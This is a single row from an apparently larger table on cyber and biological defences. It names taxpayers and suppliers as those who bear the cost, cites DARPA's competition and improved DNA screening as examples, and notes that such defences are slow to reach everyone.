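| Cyber and biological defences | Taxpayers and suppliers | DARPA's competition and improved DNA screening | Slow to reach everyone |
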